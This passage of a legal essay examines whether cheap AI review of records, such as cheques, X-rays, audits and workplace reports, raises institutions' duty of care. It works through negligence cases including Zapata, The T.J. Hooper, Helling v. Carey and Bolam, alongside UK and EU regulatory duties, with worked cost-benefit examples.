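A real bank once made a similar calculation and decided to check less. Before 1981, Rhode Island Hospital Trust National Bank examined every cheque by hand. It then began checking signatures only on cheques over $1,000, smaller cheques it had reason to suspect, and a random 1% of the remaining cheques for $100 or more. In 1985 an employee of Zapata, one of the bank's customers, stole blank cheques and forged many of them, almost all for $150 to $800. The bank had paid out $109,247 by the time Zapata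 looked closely at its statements, which had listed forged cheques for about three months.

In *Rhode Island Hospital Trust National Bank v. Zapata Corporation* (1988), Judge Breyer ruled for a bank that had stopped examining the signature on every check. Zapata had to bear the later losses from forged checks unless it could show that the bank had not used ordinary care. Most American banks examined as few signatures or fewer, and the change saved this bank about $125,000 a year. A bank official testified that forgeries had cost it $10,000 to $15,000 a year under the old system and that a study had predicted no increase. Zapata produced no contrary evidence and argued that the savings were irrelevant. Breyer rejected that argument, citing *Carroll Towing*.

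Several older decisions had required banks to look at every cheque. Breyer declined to follow them, partly because they came from "different technological circumstances". The same reasoning could bring the duty back. Inspection that was too expensive and caught too little to be part of ordinary care in 1985 might be part of it now if it has become cheap and catches a lot.

By the bank's figures, even a perfect check would have been worth no more than $15,000 a year. But those figures appear to cover only the bank's own losses, while the Hand formula includes everyone's. The Zapata forgeries alone came to seven times $15,000, and part of the loss fell on the customer. A customer who brought a similar claim today would need evidence of what forgery costs all the bank's customers, what detection software would cost, and how many genuine cheques it would flag.

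Other courts have been less willing to accept selective checking. In *Medford*, an Oregon case described by the Appellate Court of Illinois (1988), the bank paid every cheque below a threshold ($5,000, according to Breyer) without checking it. The Oregon court held that a bank's procedure must "reasonably relate to the detection of unauthorized signatures". The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent a dispute over forged cheques at NationsBank back for further proceedings because the record did not show whether the bank had used ordinary care. Evidence about costs and losses can therefore decide such a case, and cheap AI review changes that evidence.

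### Costs and benefits missing from the sum

The example includes the institution's cost of reading a flagged file but omits the cost to the person flagged, whose loan may be delayed or whose account may be frozen. If each of the 4,747 false flags cost someone about $152, the review's whole gain would disappear. That cost belongs in the burden, as the danger to people in the street did in *Cooley*, the power-line case.

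The size of this harm depends mostly on whether the institution waits for a person to confirm the flag. If it does, and the person is quick, the customer may never notice. If it acts first, the harm can be severe. The software may not be solely to blame for bad results. The law firm Sidley describes a lawsuit alleging that the American government unconstitutionally terminated more than 1,400 grants, after staff used a language model to help identify which grants to terminate. Blycha and colleagues cite Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automated the pursuit of supposed welfare debts, as a documented case of automated decisions causing widespread harm.

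Adopting AI also has fixed costs, such as contracts, security checks and training. If these came to $100,000 a year, the institution in the example would still be about $620,000 better off, counting its customers' losses. An institution with a tenth as many files would gain only $72,000 before fixed costs, so it would not owe the check. The duty to check would begin at about 14,000 files a year. Kotur worries that full AI checking could divide firms that can afford it from smaller ones that cannot. A standard of care based on burden can allow for this difference, although a small firm would have a weaker excuse for not checking if a supplier offered the same review at a price per file.

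Testing the software could be the largest fixed cost. To collect 30 errors by reading low-risk files at random, the institution would have to read about 47,500 of them, which would cost $1.9 million. It would do better to run the AI on the 5,000 files that its staff already review, which contain 40 known errors. If the AI caught 32 of those, its true sensitivity on such files would probably be between 65% and 90%. That range is wide, but even its low end is far above the 20% below which the check would not be worth its cost. This test would not show whether errors in low-risk files are harder to spot.

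Random checks can also deter deliberate errors, though not accidental ones. Checking 1% of the 95,000 files by hand would cost $38,000 and find less than one error on average, worth about $12,000. But if the errors were fraud by staff, and the fear of a check deterred two of the 60, the check would pay for itself. An institution might therefore have owed a random check before AI existed. In that case, the benefit of AI review is only what it adds to that check.

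Deterrence works best against people who cheat repeatedly. The Zapata forgeries were for $150 to $800 each and probably numbered at least 137, so a random 1% sample had about a 75% chance of including at least one. Either the sample missed every forgery, or someone at the bank examined a forged signature and saw nothing wrong.

### Would the review have prevented this loss?

A customer who proves breach must still prove causation by showing that the review would have caught this particular error and that someone would have acted on its warning in time. Grady mentions a case in which leaving a sponge in a patient was negligent as a matter of law, but the claimant could not prove that the sponge had caused the patient's death.

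In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group of lawyers and judges, applies the usual "but for" test of causation in its influential but non-binding *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (July 2026). The test is whether the harm would have happened without the breach. According to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, the taskforce sees no particular difficulty in general with applying it to AI harms.

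Proving that a missed review caused a loss may be harder than that suggests, because the AI must catch the error and staff must then deal with it properly. If the AI catches 80% of errors and staff deal properly with 60% of the real ones it flags, the review prevents only 48% of the losses. A customer with only these averages would narrowly fail to show that the review would probably have helped.

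The customer may have better evidence, though. Anyone can run the software on the unread file and see whether it flags the error, which is a fairer test than asking a human expert who already knows that something is wrong. A fair test has to use a model that was available at the time and instructions that a sensible institution would have written then, without knowing about the error. One successful run would not be enough, because models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

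In the example, the institution owes the review if the AI would catch more than the break-even share of errors, about 20%. If the AI would catch 40%, skipping the review would be a breach, but a customer relying on that average could not show that the AI would probably have caught the error that harmed them. The institution could therefore skip the review every year without ever paying damages.

Medicine has long had this problem. *Identifying and Valuing the Injury in Lost Chance Cases* explains that, under the traditional rule, a patient whose chance of recovery was already below 50% has no claim against a doctor who negligently misses the disease. Many American courts now award partial damages for the lost chance. One reason, according to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, is to avoid a "recurring pocket of legal immunity". But the law varies by state. In *Stone v Williamson*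 (2008), a case against a radiology practice and others, Chief Justice Taylor noted that a Michigan statute bars recovery for a lost opportunity unless that opportunity was greater than 50%.

Pressman (2026), in *Probabilistic Tort Law*, proposes partial damages in all tort cases. If the AI would have caught 40% of errors, and staff would have dealt with every real error it flagged, each of the 60 customers would recover 40% of their loss, or $8,000. The institution would pay $480,000, which equals the loss the review would have prevented, so it would have the right incentive to do the review. The drawback is that 36 customers would receive money for errors the AI would have missed, while the other 24 would get less than half of what they lost, and nobody could tell which customers were in which group. Still, for missed reviews this seems better than a rule that gives all of them nothing.

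English law has another way to relax the "but for" test. When several parties, each in breach of duty, cause a harm together, a defendant may be liable for materially contributing to it, even if no single contribution was necessary or sufficient. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that, according to the UKJT statement, there is no reason in principle why this could not apply to harms caused by AI. It might help a customer harmed by an error that passed through several institutions, all of which failed to check for it. It is less likely to help against a single institution, because omitting a review that would have missed the error anyway contributed nothing to the harm.

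### Checking more, checking everything and using AI

Advocates of a higher standard often conflate a duty to check more with a duty to check everything or a duty to use AI. The numerical example supports a duty to check more. It seems to support a duty to check everything, since the AI reads all 95,000 files, only because the files are assumed to be equally risky.

Suppose instead that 35,000 of the files contain 55 of the errors and the other 60,000 contain five. Reviewing the 35,000 would cost about $89,000 and prevent $880,000 of loss. Reviewing the 60,000 would cost about $150,000, mostly for checking false flags, and prevent $80,000. The institution would have a duty to review the 35,000 files but not the other 60,000, even at $0.50 each, although the total loss prevented by reviewing both groups would exceed the total cost.

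Even if institutions had a duty to check everything, they would not be required to catch every problem. Grady describes a Georgia nightclub where security staff and police patted down every customer in two stages but missed a weapon that one customer used to attack another. The court ruled for the club. Grady reasons that holding defendants liable for every lapse in an elaborate system would punish them for investing in safety.

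A duty to check more also leaves the institution free to choose its method. It could use older software, like Cormack and Grossman's method for legal documents, or redesign its forms so that the error becomes impossible. But American claimants usually have to name the precaution the defendant should have taken, and AI review will often be the only affordable one they can name. A claim about too little checking can therefore easily become a claim about failing to use AI.

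Blycha and colleagues go further, arguing that once a tool can perform a duty at machine speed and at reasonable cost, the law treats using it as part of the standard of care. Their examples are workplace safety law, vehicle and aviation standards, court rules on document review, and enforcement against money laundering. These show that legislators, regulators and courts writing procedural rules have sometimes required new technology, but not that a judge in an ordinary negligence case would require it because it was cheap.

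The UKJT statement uses a different test for professionals. As Mishcon de Reya quotes it, they could be liable for failing to use AI where "a competent member of their profession would have done so". On that wording, an accountant or a radiologist might have no duty to use a cheap and accurate tool as long as competent colleagues weren't using it.

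## Can an institution be negligent for not using AI that its peers do not use?

An institution can in principle be negligent for not using AI that its peers do not use, but the claim is easier to make against a shipping company or a bank than against a doctor, because courts give more weight to custom in medicine. A doctor who does what other competent doctors do has close to a complete defence, whereas a business that follows its competitors has only some evidence of reasonable care, which a claimant can rebut.

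Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, notes that respecting custom helps courts find facts, makes their decisions more predictable and protects defendants from a judge's biases. But a standard based only on custom would discourage change. A doctor who tried a better method would risk liability whenever it went wrong, but would be safe keeping to the old one. Hospitals could keep leaving X-rays unread without being negligent, as long as other hospitals did the same.

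### Tugs without radios

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather. The next day a gale caught them off the New Jersey coast, and the last barge in each tow sprang a leak and later sank. Hand (1932) found that both barges were unfit for the voyage because they leaked in an ordinary March gale and their pumps failed. The harder question was whether the tugs should have been at sea.

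Radio forecasts from Arlington had predicted stronger winds. Four other tows heading north had received the morning forecast or a similar one and sheltered behind the breakwater. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* missed the forecasts because their only radios, which belonged to the crews, did not work. No law required a tug to carry a radio, according to Quimbee's *The T.J. Hooper*, a case summary for law students.

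Hand nevertheless held the tugs liable for half the loss of the barges and, jointly with the barges, for the loss of the coal. Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper* reproduces the passage in which Hand observed that an adequate radio cost little, was reasonably reliable if maintained, and gave the tows obvious protection. Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

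Those sentences go further than the decision did. Hand found that there was "no custom at all" about radios, because only some tugs had them. He said a court could then hold that the careful owners were right and the others too slack. The case therefore directly supports a claim against a bank if a few of its competitors already use AI review and it works well. If no bank uses it, the claimant can rely only on Hand's remark about universal disregard. The case also concerned a vessel's seaworthiness, and a judge decided it without a jury.

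Hand could tell what a working radio would have changed because the masters who heard the forecast took shelter. A claimant today could use similar evidence if a comparable institution's AI had caught the same kind of error.

Accounts differ on whether the owner of the tugs was following its peers. According to Quimbee, the evidence at the trial, which Coxe decided in *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp*, was that using a radio was "almost . . . a universal practice". Hand thought it unfair to speak of a general custom, since only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios and the others relied on their crews. Both accounts can be true if most tugs carried a radio that the owner had not paid for. But if nearly every tug had a working set, the *Hooper* fell below the custom of the trade, and the case is a weaker precedent for overriding custom than its reputation suggests.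 *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (Epstein, 1992) examined the theory and history of custom that led up to the case. In *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe*, Epstein still defended custom across a wide range of tort and contract disputes.

The defence of custom is strongest when the victim is a customer who could have paid for more care. The barge owner had a towing contract and might have asked for a radio. A bank's customers also have a contract, but few could find out how the bank checks its payments. When a public authority wrongly refuses someone a benefit, that person has no contract with it.

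Chatbots that employees use on their own initiative, and that their institution neither supplies nor supervises, are a modern counterpart to the crews' broken radios. An institution in this position cannot easily claim to have adopted AI review. It would also struggle to argue that the technology was unknown in its trade.

### A cheap eye test

The tugs' owner could at least see other vessels using radios. In *Helling v. Carey*, the Washington State Supreme Court considered a precaution that a whole profession had decided against.

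Barbara Helling first saw the defendants, two eye doctors in partnership, in 1959, when they fitted her with contact lenses. She went back nine times before one of them measured the pressure in her eyes in October 1968. She had glaucoma, a disease in which fluid drains poorly from the eye and the rising pressure damages the optic nerve. At 32, she had lost essentially all her peripheral vision and had only a narrow field of central vision left. The doctor who made the diagnosis thought she had probably had the disease for at least ten years.

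In *Helling v. Carey* (Hunter, 1974), experts on both sides agreed that eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma. Only about one in 25,000 of those patients had it, compared with two or three in 100 older patients. A jury found for the doctors and the state's appeal court upheld the verdict, but the state's Supreme Court reversed it. Hunter, writing for the court, reasoned that the test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive, and that a younger patient was entitled to the same protection as an older one. Citing *The T.J. Hooper*, the court held the doctors negligent as a matter of law and ordered a new trial only on the amount of damages.

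The main criticism of *Helling* is that the test, though cheap, produced expensive false alarms. Hunter did not discuss false alarms. Justice Utter, who agreed with the result, mentioned that a high reading requires further tests to confirm or rule out the disease, but did not consider their cost.

Berz gives an example from breast screening in which the test catches 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. If the eye pressure test had the same error rates, there would be about four false alarms for every real case found among patients over 40, and about 2,500 among patients under 40. If a follow-up examination cost ten times as much as the pressure test, following up false alarms would cost nearly as much as testing everyone. At $5 a pressure test, testing and follow-up would cost about $240,000 for every 25,000 patients under 40, one of whom would have glaucoma.

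A court might still think that a 32-year-old's sight was worth that. Utter also noted that the pressure is generally detectable for five to ten years before the damage becomes permanent, so doctors would not have to repeat the test at every visit. But the court did not do this calculation before deciding that no reasonable doctor could omit the test. UNLV's *Chapter 4.B.3*, a bibliography for law students, lists work on the economics of the decision, including a 1978 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a 1996 study of the cost-effectiveness of glaucoma screening.

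A court could make the same mistake with AI review. A judge who hears from one injured person and learns that the check would have cost a few cents may not consider the thousands of people it would have wrongly flagged.

Utter also found it illogical to call doctors careless when they had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. He thought the court was really deciding that an innocent patient should not bear the loss. That comes close to strict liability, which makes defendants pay even when they are not at fault.

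Washington's legislature responded in 1975 with a statute that tied the standard to the skill, care and learning of others in the same profession. In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), however, the state's Supreme Court held that reasonable prudence could still require more care than the profession exercised. The claimant was a 54-year-old woman whose severe short-sightedness doubled her risk of glaucoma. Another Washington statute refers to a "reasonably prudent" provider of health care. LexPlug's *Harris v. Groth* explains that Utter, by then writing for the majority, interpreted those words as adopting *Helling* rather than overruling it. But few courts in other states have followed *Helling*.

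### Why professionals have more protection

Most American states have traditionally judged doctors by what doctors customarily do, but that has begun to change. According to Epocrates' *Malpractice a new legal standard for medical negligence*, the American Law Institute's recent restatement of malpractice law still gives weight to prevailing practice but lets juries override it if it falls short of modern standards. The new standard also requires only competence, so a doctor of below-median skill can meet it. The average radiologist is therefore not negligent merely because software performs better.

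Architects and engineers have similar protection. Clark Hill's *Navigating the AI revolution* notes that following building codes or accepted practice often meets the standard of care, even if safer technology was available. The law firm expects this protection to shrink as AI tools become more widely available and reasonably reliable.

In England, a professional can defend a negligence claim by showing that they followed a practice accepted by only a minority of their profession. The leading case is *Bolam* (1957), in which a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy. The hospital had not used relaxant drugs or physical restraint to control the convulsions, and doctors disagreed about whether either was necessary. The hospital was not negligent, because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what it had done. Under this test, a radiologist who did not use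 AI could win by showing that a responsible group of radiologists did not use it either, even if most of the profession did.

*Bolitho* (1997) limits this defence. A child died after a doctor failed to intubate him, and the House of Lords accepted the doctor's expert evidence that intubation had not been necessary. But it said that professional opinion must have a logical basis, and that experts who rely on a balance of risks and benefits must have weighed them. Berz cites *Marriott v West Midlands* (1999) as a case in which a judge applied this limit. A doctor had not referred a patient for further investigation, and the judge found that decision logically indefensible because of the small chance of very serious harm.

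Cheap AI review could make *Bolitho* matter more. If the profession left films unread because it had too few readers, software that relieves the shortage removes the reason for the practice. Experts who defended the practice without looking at the software would not have weighed its risks and benefits. Their defence would be stronger if they could point to the software's false alarms or to poor results on their own patients.

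New South Wales has a similar rule. Under section 5O of its Civil Liability Act 2002, a professional is not negligent if they acted in a way that peers in Australia widely accepted as competent, unless the court considers the peers' opinion irrational.

English courts also judge conduct by what people knew at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were paralysed by an anaesthetic that had been contaminated through invisible cracks in its glass containers. Nobody knew of that danger at the time of the operations in 1947, so the hospital was not liable. By the same rule, if an institution left a file unread in 2022, a court should judge that failure by the AI available in 2022, even if a 2026 model finds the error at once.

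But a defendant that knows more than its peers can face a higher standard. Berz notes that courts take into account any relevant knowledge a defendant has beyond the ordinary. If a hospital has tried out an AI system and seen it find cancers that the hospital's radiologists missed, its defense that other hospitals don't use the system will be less convincing.

*Bolam* may not protect every decision an institution makes. Whether a shadow on a film needs a follow-up scan is a matter of medical judgement, but whether to buy software to check films that nobody reads is partly a decision about equipment, like the decision about radios in *The T.J. Hooper*. The more a hospital's reasons concern budgets and staffing, the less obvious it is that a court should defer to medical opinion about them.

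### The radiologist, the auditor and the solicitor

The UKJT statement applies these English rules to AI. An earlier version went out for consultation in January and February 2026, according to 5RB's *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published*.

The taskforce treats AI as a tool. Whether a professional should use it is therefore the same question as for any other tool, and the answer depends on professional bodies' rules and guidance and on expert evidence about what competent people in the field do. The answer can also change as tools that were once rare become normal. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* sets out the statement's three examples of a possible breach:

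- A radiologist does not use an AI system that is extremely effective at finding cancerous tumours and was available at a reasonable cost.
- An auditor does not use AI to help detect anomalies and fraud in a business with a very large number of similar transactions, where "individual human review would be impossible in practical terms".
- A solicitor does not advise a client to consider an AI-assisted tool for reviewing large volumes of documents.

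The auditor example is the closest authority on whether cheap review raises the standard of care. Human auditors were excused from reading every transaction because nobody could, but in the example that same fact is a reason to use AI. If the taskforce is right, an institution that pleads the burden defence by saying it had far too many records to read may help prove the case against it.

But auditing standards allow sampling, so an auditor would argue that a sample, together with tests of the company's controls, was reasonable care. The claimant would have to show why it was not. The example does not include a false alarm rate, which could decide whether the review was worth its cost.

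The radiologist example comes closer to the Hand formula because it mentions both effectiveness and cost. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) links it to *Bolitho* because a court could criticise the radiologist if the decision not to use the system did not withstand logical analysis. However, the firm expects *Bolam* to remain central. The solicitor example requires much less than the other two, since the solicitor only has to raise the possibility of using AI and the client can refuse. A general duty of this kind would be easy to meet. Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* suggests something like it when it says competent professionals may be expected at least to consider using AI.

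None of the examples mentions whether other radiologists, auditors or solicitors already use the tool. The wording of the test is also not quite consistent on whether peers' use matters. Browne Jacobson describes liability where a competent professional "would have" used AI, which depends on what colleagues actually do. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* quotes the test as whether "a reasonable professional of a comparable rank/specialism should have used AI". A court could apply the second version against a whole profession that had fallen behind. But the taskforce also relies on expert evidence about what competent professionals do, so an English claimant would be unwise to expect a decision like *Helling*.

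Courts have had little chance to settle the matter. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior judge who chairs the taskforce, wrote in his foreword that few cases on liability for AI had reached the courts. Clyde & Co, Browne Jacobson and Mandagere (2026, *You could be liable for not using AI*) all discuss liability for failing to use AI, but none cites a judgment that imposed it. For now, a claimant has to argue by analogy from cases about radios and eye tests.

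Clyde & Co adds that such a claimant may struggle to prove causation if nobody can reproduce what the AI would have found. Mandagere describes a principle that could help. When a defendant's own breach causes a gap in the evidence, the court judges the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), for example, the claimant could not easily prove how loud the noise had been because the employer had not measured the noise to which it exposed its crew. A court might treat an institution the same way if it should have run an AI review, or kept the records needed to run one later, and did not.

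### Can better average results create a duty?

Froomkin and colleagues argued in 2019 that once machines are demonstrably better at diagnosis, "malpractice law will require the use of the superior technology" in some areas of medicine (quoted in Berz). Berz disagrees, arguing first in a 2024 post on the *Oxford Business Law Blog* and then at length in *Medical Law Review* that a doctor who doesn't use an AI system is not negligent merely because the system performs better on average.

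Berz argues in part that hospitals often know too little about how the software will perform on their own patients. Software can score well on tests and still fail seriously. In one study Berz cites, AI models of a kind that hospitals widely use failed to detect up to two-thirds of critical injuries. Doctors can rely on the drugs they prescribe having met clear standards of safety and effectiveness, but approval of an AI device gives much weaker assurance.

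Berz also argues that the average doctor is the wrong comparison. A claimant should have to show that the software would have done better than this doctor, with this patient, and such evidence rarely exists. Even if the software does better on average, it may do worse for a racial minority or for patients with a rare condition if it was trained mostly on other people's data. Berz objects to sacrificing these patients to improve results for everyone else.

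Suppose a set of films contains 100 cancers, 90 in patients from a well-represented group and 10 in patients from a minority. Radiologists find 70% of the cancers in each group, or 63 and 7. Software finds 80% in the larger group and 50% in the minority, or 72 and 5. Switching to the software raises the hospital's overall detection rate from 70% to 77%, but two more patients in the minority have their cancer missed. A court that looked only at the overall rate would require the hospital to use the software, even though it would leave patients in the minority worse off.

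The objection is much weaker when nobody would otherwise look, as at Portsmouth. If no radiologist reads the films in the example, the software still finds five of the ten cancers in the minority group, and without it none would be found. The court also doesn't need to compare the software's skill with an individual radiologist's. Most arguments for AI review concern records that institutions leave unread.

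False alarms could still make the minority worse off. If software wrongly flags one group's payments or benefit claims more often than another's, that group suffers more frozen accounts and delays, even if nobody was reading the records before. An institution should therefore measure sensitivity and the false alarm rate for each group before relying on overall averages. That may be difficult for small groups, since a reliable estimate requires a fair number of known errors. But human reviewers may treat groups differently too, and an institution that has never measured their performance cannot assume that the old system was fairer.

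The opacity argument is also weaker for many kinds of record. Berz writes about machine-learning tools for diagnosis and expressly leaves out generative AI. If a language model flags an invoice because its hours add up to more than a day, an accountant can check the invoice without knowing how the model works. Some medical software also now has evidence of results in practice, such as the MASAI trial, and a hospital can rely on that evidence even if no one can explain why the software marked a particular shadow.

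Berz does accept that a duty to use AI can arise, but only if the software has regulatory approval, a body such as NICE (which assesses treatments and technology for the NHS) has endorsed it, and its makers have disclosed enough about its purpose, training data and limits for doctors to judge when to use it. Once those conditions are met, a doctor who does not use it has to explain why. Good reasons would be that the tool was unavailable, that the patient was unlike those it was designed for, or that the patient refused, but general unease about AI would not be enough.

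These conditions are sensible for an individual doctor, who cannot test the software alone, but less convincing as a defence for a large hospital or bank, which has the means to test it. Berz aims to move some of the responsibility from doctors to the organisations that design, approve and endorse the systems. Many institutions also have no equivalent of NICE. If no duty could arise until an official body had endorsed a tool, delay by that body would protect everyone from liability, just as delay by an industry would have done if Hand had treated custom as conclusive.

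A court could treat endorsement as strong evidence but also let a claimant prove the same things another way. The claimant would need to show good results on similar records, acceptable results for the groups affected, and a practical way for staff to check the flags. This seems a better test than waiting for endorsement if nobody reads the records now, but Berz's stricter test is easier to defend if the AI would replace a competent human reader.

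A duty to use AI also need not include a duty to follow its advice. Berz describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of AI models outperformed 85% of doctors, but groups that combined people and AI were more accurate still, because people and AI made different mistakes. Evidence like this supports having both a doctor and software read the records, but not holding every doctor liable who looks at a flag and reasonably disagrees with it.

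### When an institution cannot afford it

Software is only part of the cost of adopting AI. Berz reports that the NHS lists 29 compliance steps for introducing AI, of which it considers 20 legally necessary, and hospitals also have to train staff and fit the software into their systems. These fixed costs burden small hospitals most.

Lack of money is a weaker excuse. The standard of care is objective, so courts do not usually lower it for a defendant who is inexperienced or poor. One exception is *Goldman v Hargrave* (1967), in which lightning set fire to a tree on a farmer's land and the fire later spread to his neighbours. The Privy Council said that the care required of a landowner in that position depended partly on the landowner's means. But the farmer had not created the danger, whereas a bank chooses to process millions of payments and earns money from them.

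English decisions on public services point in different directions. In *Knight v Home Office* (1990), a mentally ill prisoner killed himself in a prison hospital wing. The judge held that the prison did not have to match the staffing of a psychiatric hospital, although he did not accept that a shortage of funds would always be a defence. In *Bull v Devon Area Health Authority* (1993), a mother at a hospital split between two sites waited more than an hour after the birth of her first twin before a suitably experienced doctor delivered the second. The Court of Appeal found the health authority liable, even though it had difficulty covering both sites. A hospital may provide a more modest service than a specialist centre, but the service must be reasonably safe.

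New South Wales gives public authorities more explicit protection. Under section 42 of the Civil Liability Act 2002, a court must consider the authority's functions in light of the money and other resources reasonably available to it. A claimant cannot challenge how the authority generally allocates those resources. The authority can also rely on its compliance with general procedures and applicable standards as evidence that it acted properly.

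As AI review gets cheaper, an authority will find it harder to argue that the review was beyond its reasonably available resources. But it can still argue that it chose to spend its budget on nurses, and a court may not second-guess that general choice. That protection is less likely to cover a hospital that has already paid for the software and carelessly leaves one clinic's films out of the review.

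A related immunity protects the United States government from negligence suits over discretionary decisions that involve policy, which can include decisions about how to spend a budget. A federal hospital's decision not to fund AI screening might therefore be immune, even though its doctors can be liable for misreading a scan.

The UKJT statement's test refers to professionals of a comparable rank or specialism, but it is less clear how it applies to people with the same qualifications and very different budgets. For example, a two-partner accountancy firm and a global one both employ qualified auditors. The small firm's best argument for not using AI may be that it lacks the staff to follow up what the AI flags. DAC Beachcroft says it is not yet clear how the standard will develop, given the differences in adoption, resources and support across each profession.

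## Which regulatory duties already rise as checking gets cheaper?

Many regulatory duties depend expressly on cost or on the technology available, so they can grow as checking gets cheaper, without a new statute or precedent. A bank or an employer facing a regulator is therefore often less able to defend itself by pointing to what competent peers do than a radiologist or solicitor facing a negligence claim. The regulator usually doesn't have to find an injured customer or prove that the missing check would have caught a particular error. But most of these rules require effort in proportion to risk, which is much less than exhaustive review.

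### Rules that mention cost

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contains one such duty. Article 32, which the UK kept after leaving the EU, requires organisations that handle personal data to protect it with measures appropriate to the risk. When choosing these measures, they must take into account "the state of the art, the costs of implementation" and the nature and purposes of the processing.

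Hospitals, for instance, log each time an employee opens a patient's record. Nobody can read millions of log entries, so a hospital might investigate only when a patient complains. If software can now pick out a clerk who keeps opening her neighbours' files, the state of the art has improved and the cost of using it has fallen. The hospital's old practice may then no longer be appropriate to the risk, even though the wording of Article 32 hasn't changed. The EDPB, the board of EU data protection regulators, interprets "state of the art" in a nearby article as requiring organisations to keep up with technological progress.

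NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, uses similar language for organisations such as energy companies, hospitals and cloud providers. Article 21 requires a level of security appropriate to the risk, given the state of the art, relevant standards and "the cost of implementation". It also takes into account the organisation's size and the likelihood and severity of incidents. The required measures include handling vulnerabilities, where AI that reads code could matter most. But under Article 25, governments may not impose a particular type of technology when they encourage the use of security standards. A company that achieved good security without AI would therefore not fall short merely because it hadn't used AI.

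A broadly worded duty can also rise as checking gets cheaper, even if it doesn't mention cost. Blycha and colleagues cite *ASIC v RI Advice* (2022), in which an Australian court held that a financial firm had breached its general licence obligations by inadequately managing a known cyber risk.

The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive comes closest to regulating review itself. Article 17 makes a video platform liable for infringing uploads that it has no licence for, unless it shows that it made "best efforts" to get a licence and to keep out works that their owners had identified. The standard for those efforts depends partly on "the availability of suitable and effective means and their cost for service providers". Platforms less than three years old with a turnover below €10 million have lighter duties, but those with more than five million visitors a month must also try to stop infringing works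 from reappearing.

Article 17 also deals with false alarms, which the Hand formula leaves to whoever applies it. Platforms may not block lawful uploads such as parodies and reviews, and a person has to review any decision that a user disputes. Poland argued that the rule still violated freedom of expression. In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that the rule restricts that freedom lawfully, but that a filter which cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with it. So a filter with a high false alarm rate does not become compulsory just because it is cheap. The directive also rules out a general duty to monitor.

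### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

The burden defence is harder to use under British workplace safety law than in negligence. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The usual definition of that phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, a section of underground roadway collapsed and killed Mr Edwards, and the Coal Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much.

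The Court of Appeal found for Edwards's widow. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that the mine's owner had an absolute duty to make the roadway secure and could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable. To prove that, the owner had to show that the sacrifice involved in securing the roadway, "whether in money, time or trouble", was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

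This differs from the Hand formula in two ways. In an ordinary negligence claim, the injured person has to prove that the defendant should have done more, whereas here the defendant has to prove that it did enough. And a precaution can be compulsory even if it costs more than the harm it would prevent. The employer is excused only if

B > k × P × L

where k is greater than 1. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, does not set a fixed value for k. In HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, it explains that the permitted disproportion is larger for larger risks. Evidence to the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers, and between about two and ten for risks to the public.

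Suppose a warehouse company has 50,000 forklift inspection reports a year, and reading them all for overlooked faults would prevent accidents with an expected cost of £40,000. If human readers charge £400,000, ten times the benefit, the company can call that grossly disproportionate. If AI review and its follow-up cost £80,000, the ratio falls to two. The company would still not owe the review under the Hand formula, because it costs twice what it saves, but under the 1974 Act the company would struggle to defend leaving the reports unread. As prices fall, safety law can therefore require a check well before negligence law does.

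HSE judges most employers against "good practice", meaning the controls that it has recognised as satisfying the law. Its guidance *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) lists a fall in the cost of controls as one reason good practice may change. Employers also have a continuing duty to review their precautions, and HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* notes that new technology may make a higher standard reasonably practicable.

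But HSE tells its inspectors not to assume that a high standard binds everyone just because a few employers have adopted it. They should not enforce it until HSE has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice. This is more cautious than *The T.J. Hooper*, in which Hand was willing to fault tug owners because some of their competitors had radios. HSE also accepts that the best available control may cost too much, and that an employer may not have to bring old equipment up to modern standards.

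Some safety lawyers think that HSE relies too heavily on *Edwards*. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* points out that *Edwards* was a civil claim for personal injury, decided 25 years before the 1974 Act, whereas HSE brings criminal prosecutions. In *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty’s Inspector of Factories* (1990), a House of Lords case under the 1974 Act, Lord Jauncey described weighing the likelihood of a risk against the means of eliminating it, including the cost. If courts required only that balance, k would be closer to 1, but cheaper checking would still weaken an employer's excuse for not checking.

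### What prosecutors ask about compliance

American prosecutors compare what a company spends on catching wrongdoing with what it spends on making money. The Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* guides their decisions about whether to charge a company and how large a penalty to seek. They ask whether the company's compliance programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. Since the department last substantially revised the guidance in September 2024, they have also asked whether the company uses better technology to find business opportunities than to detect and reduce risks.

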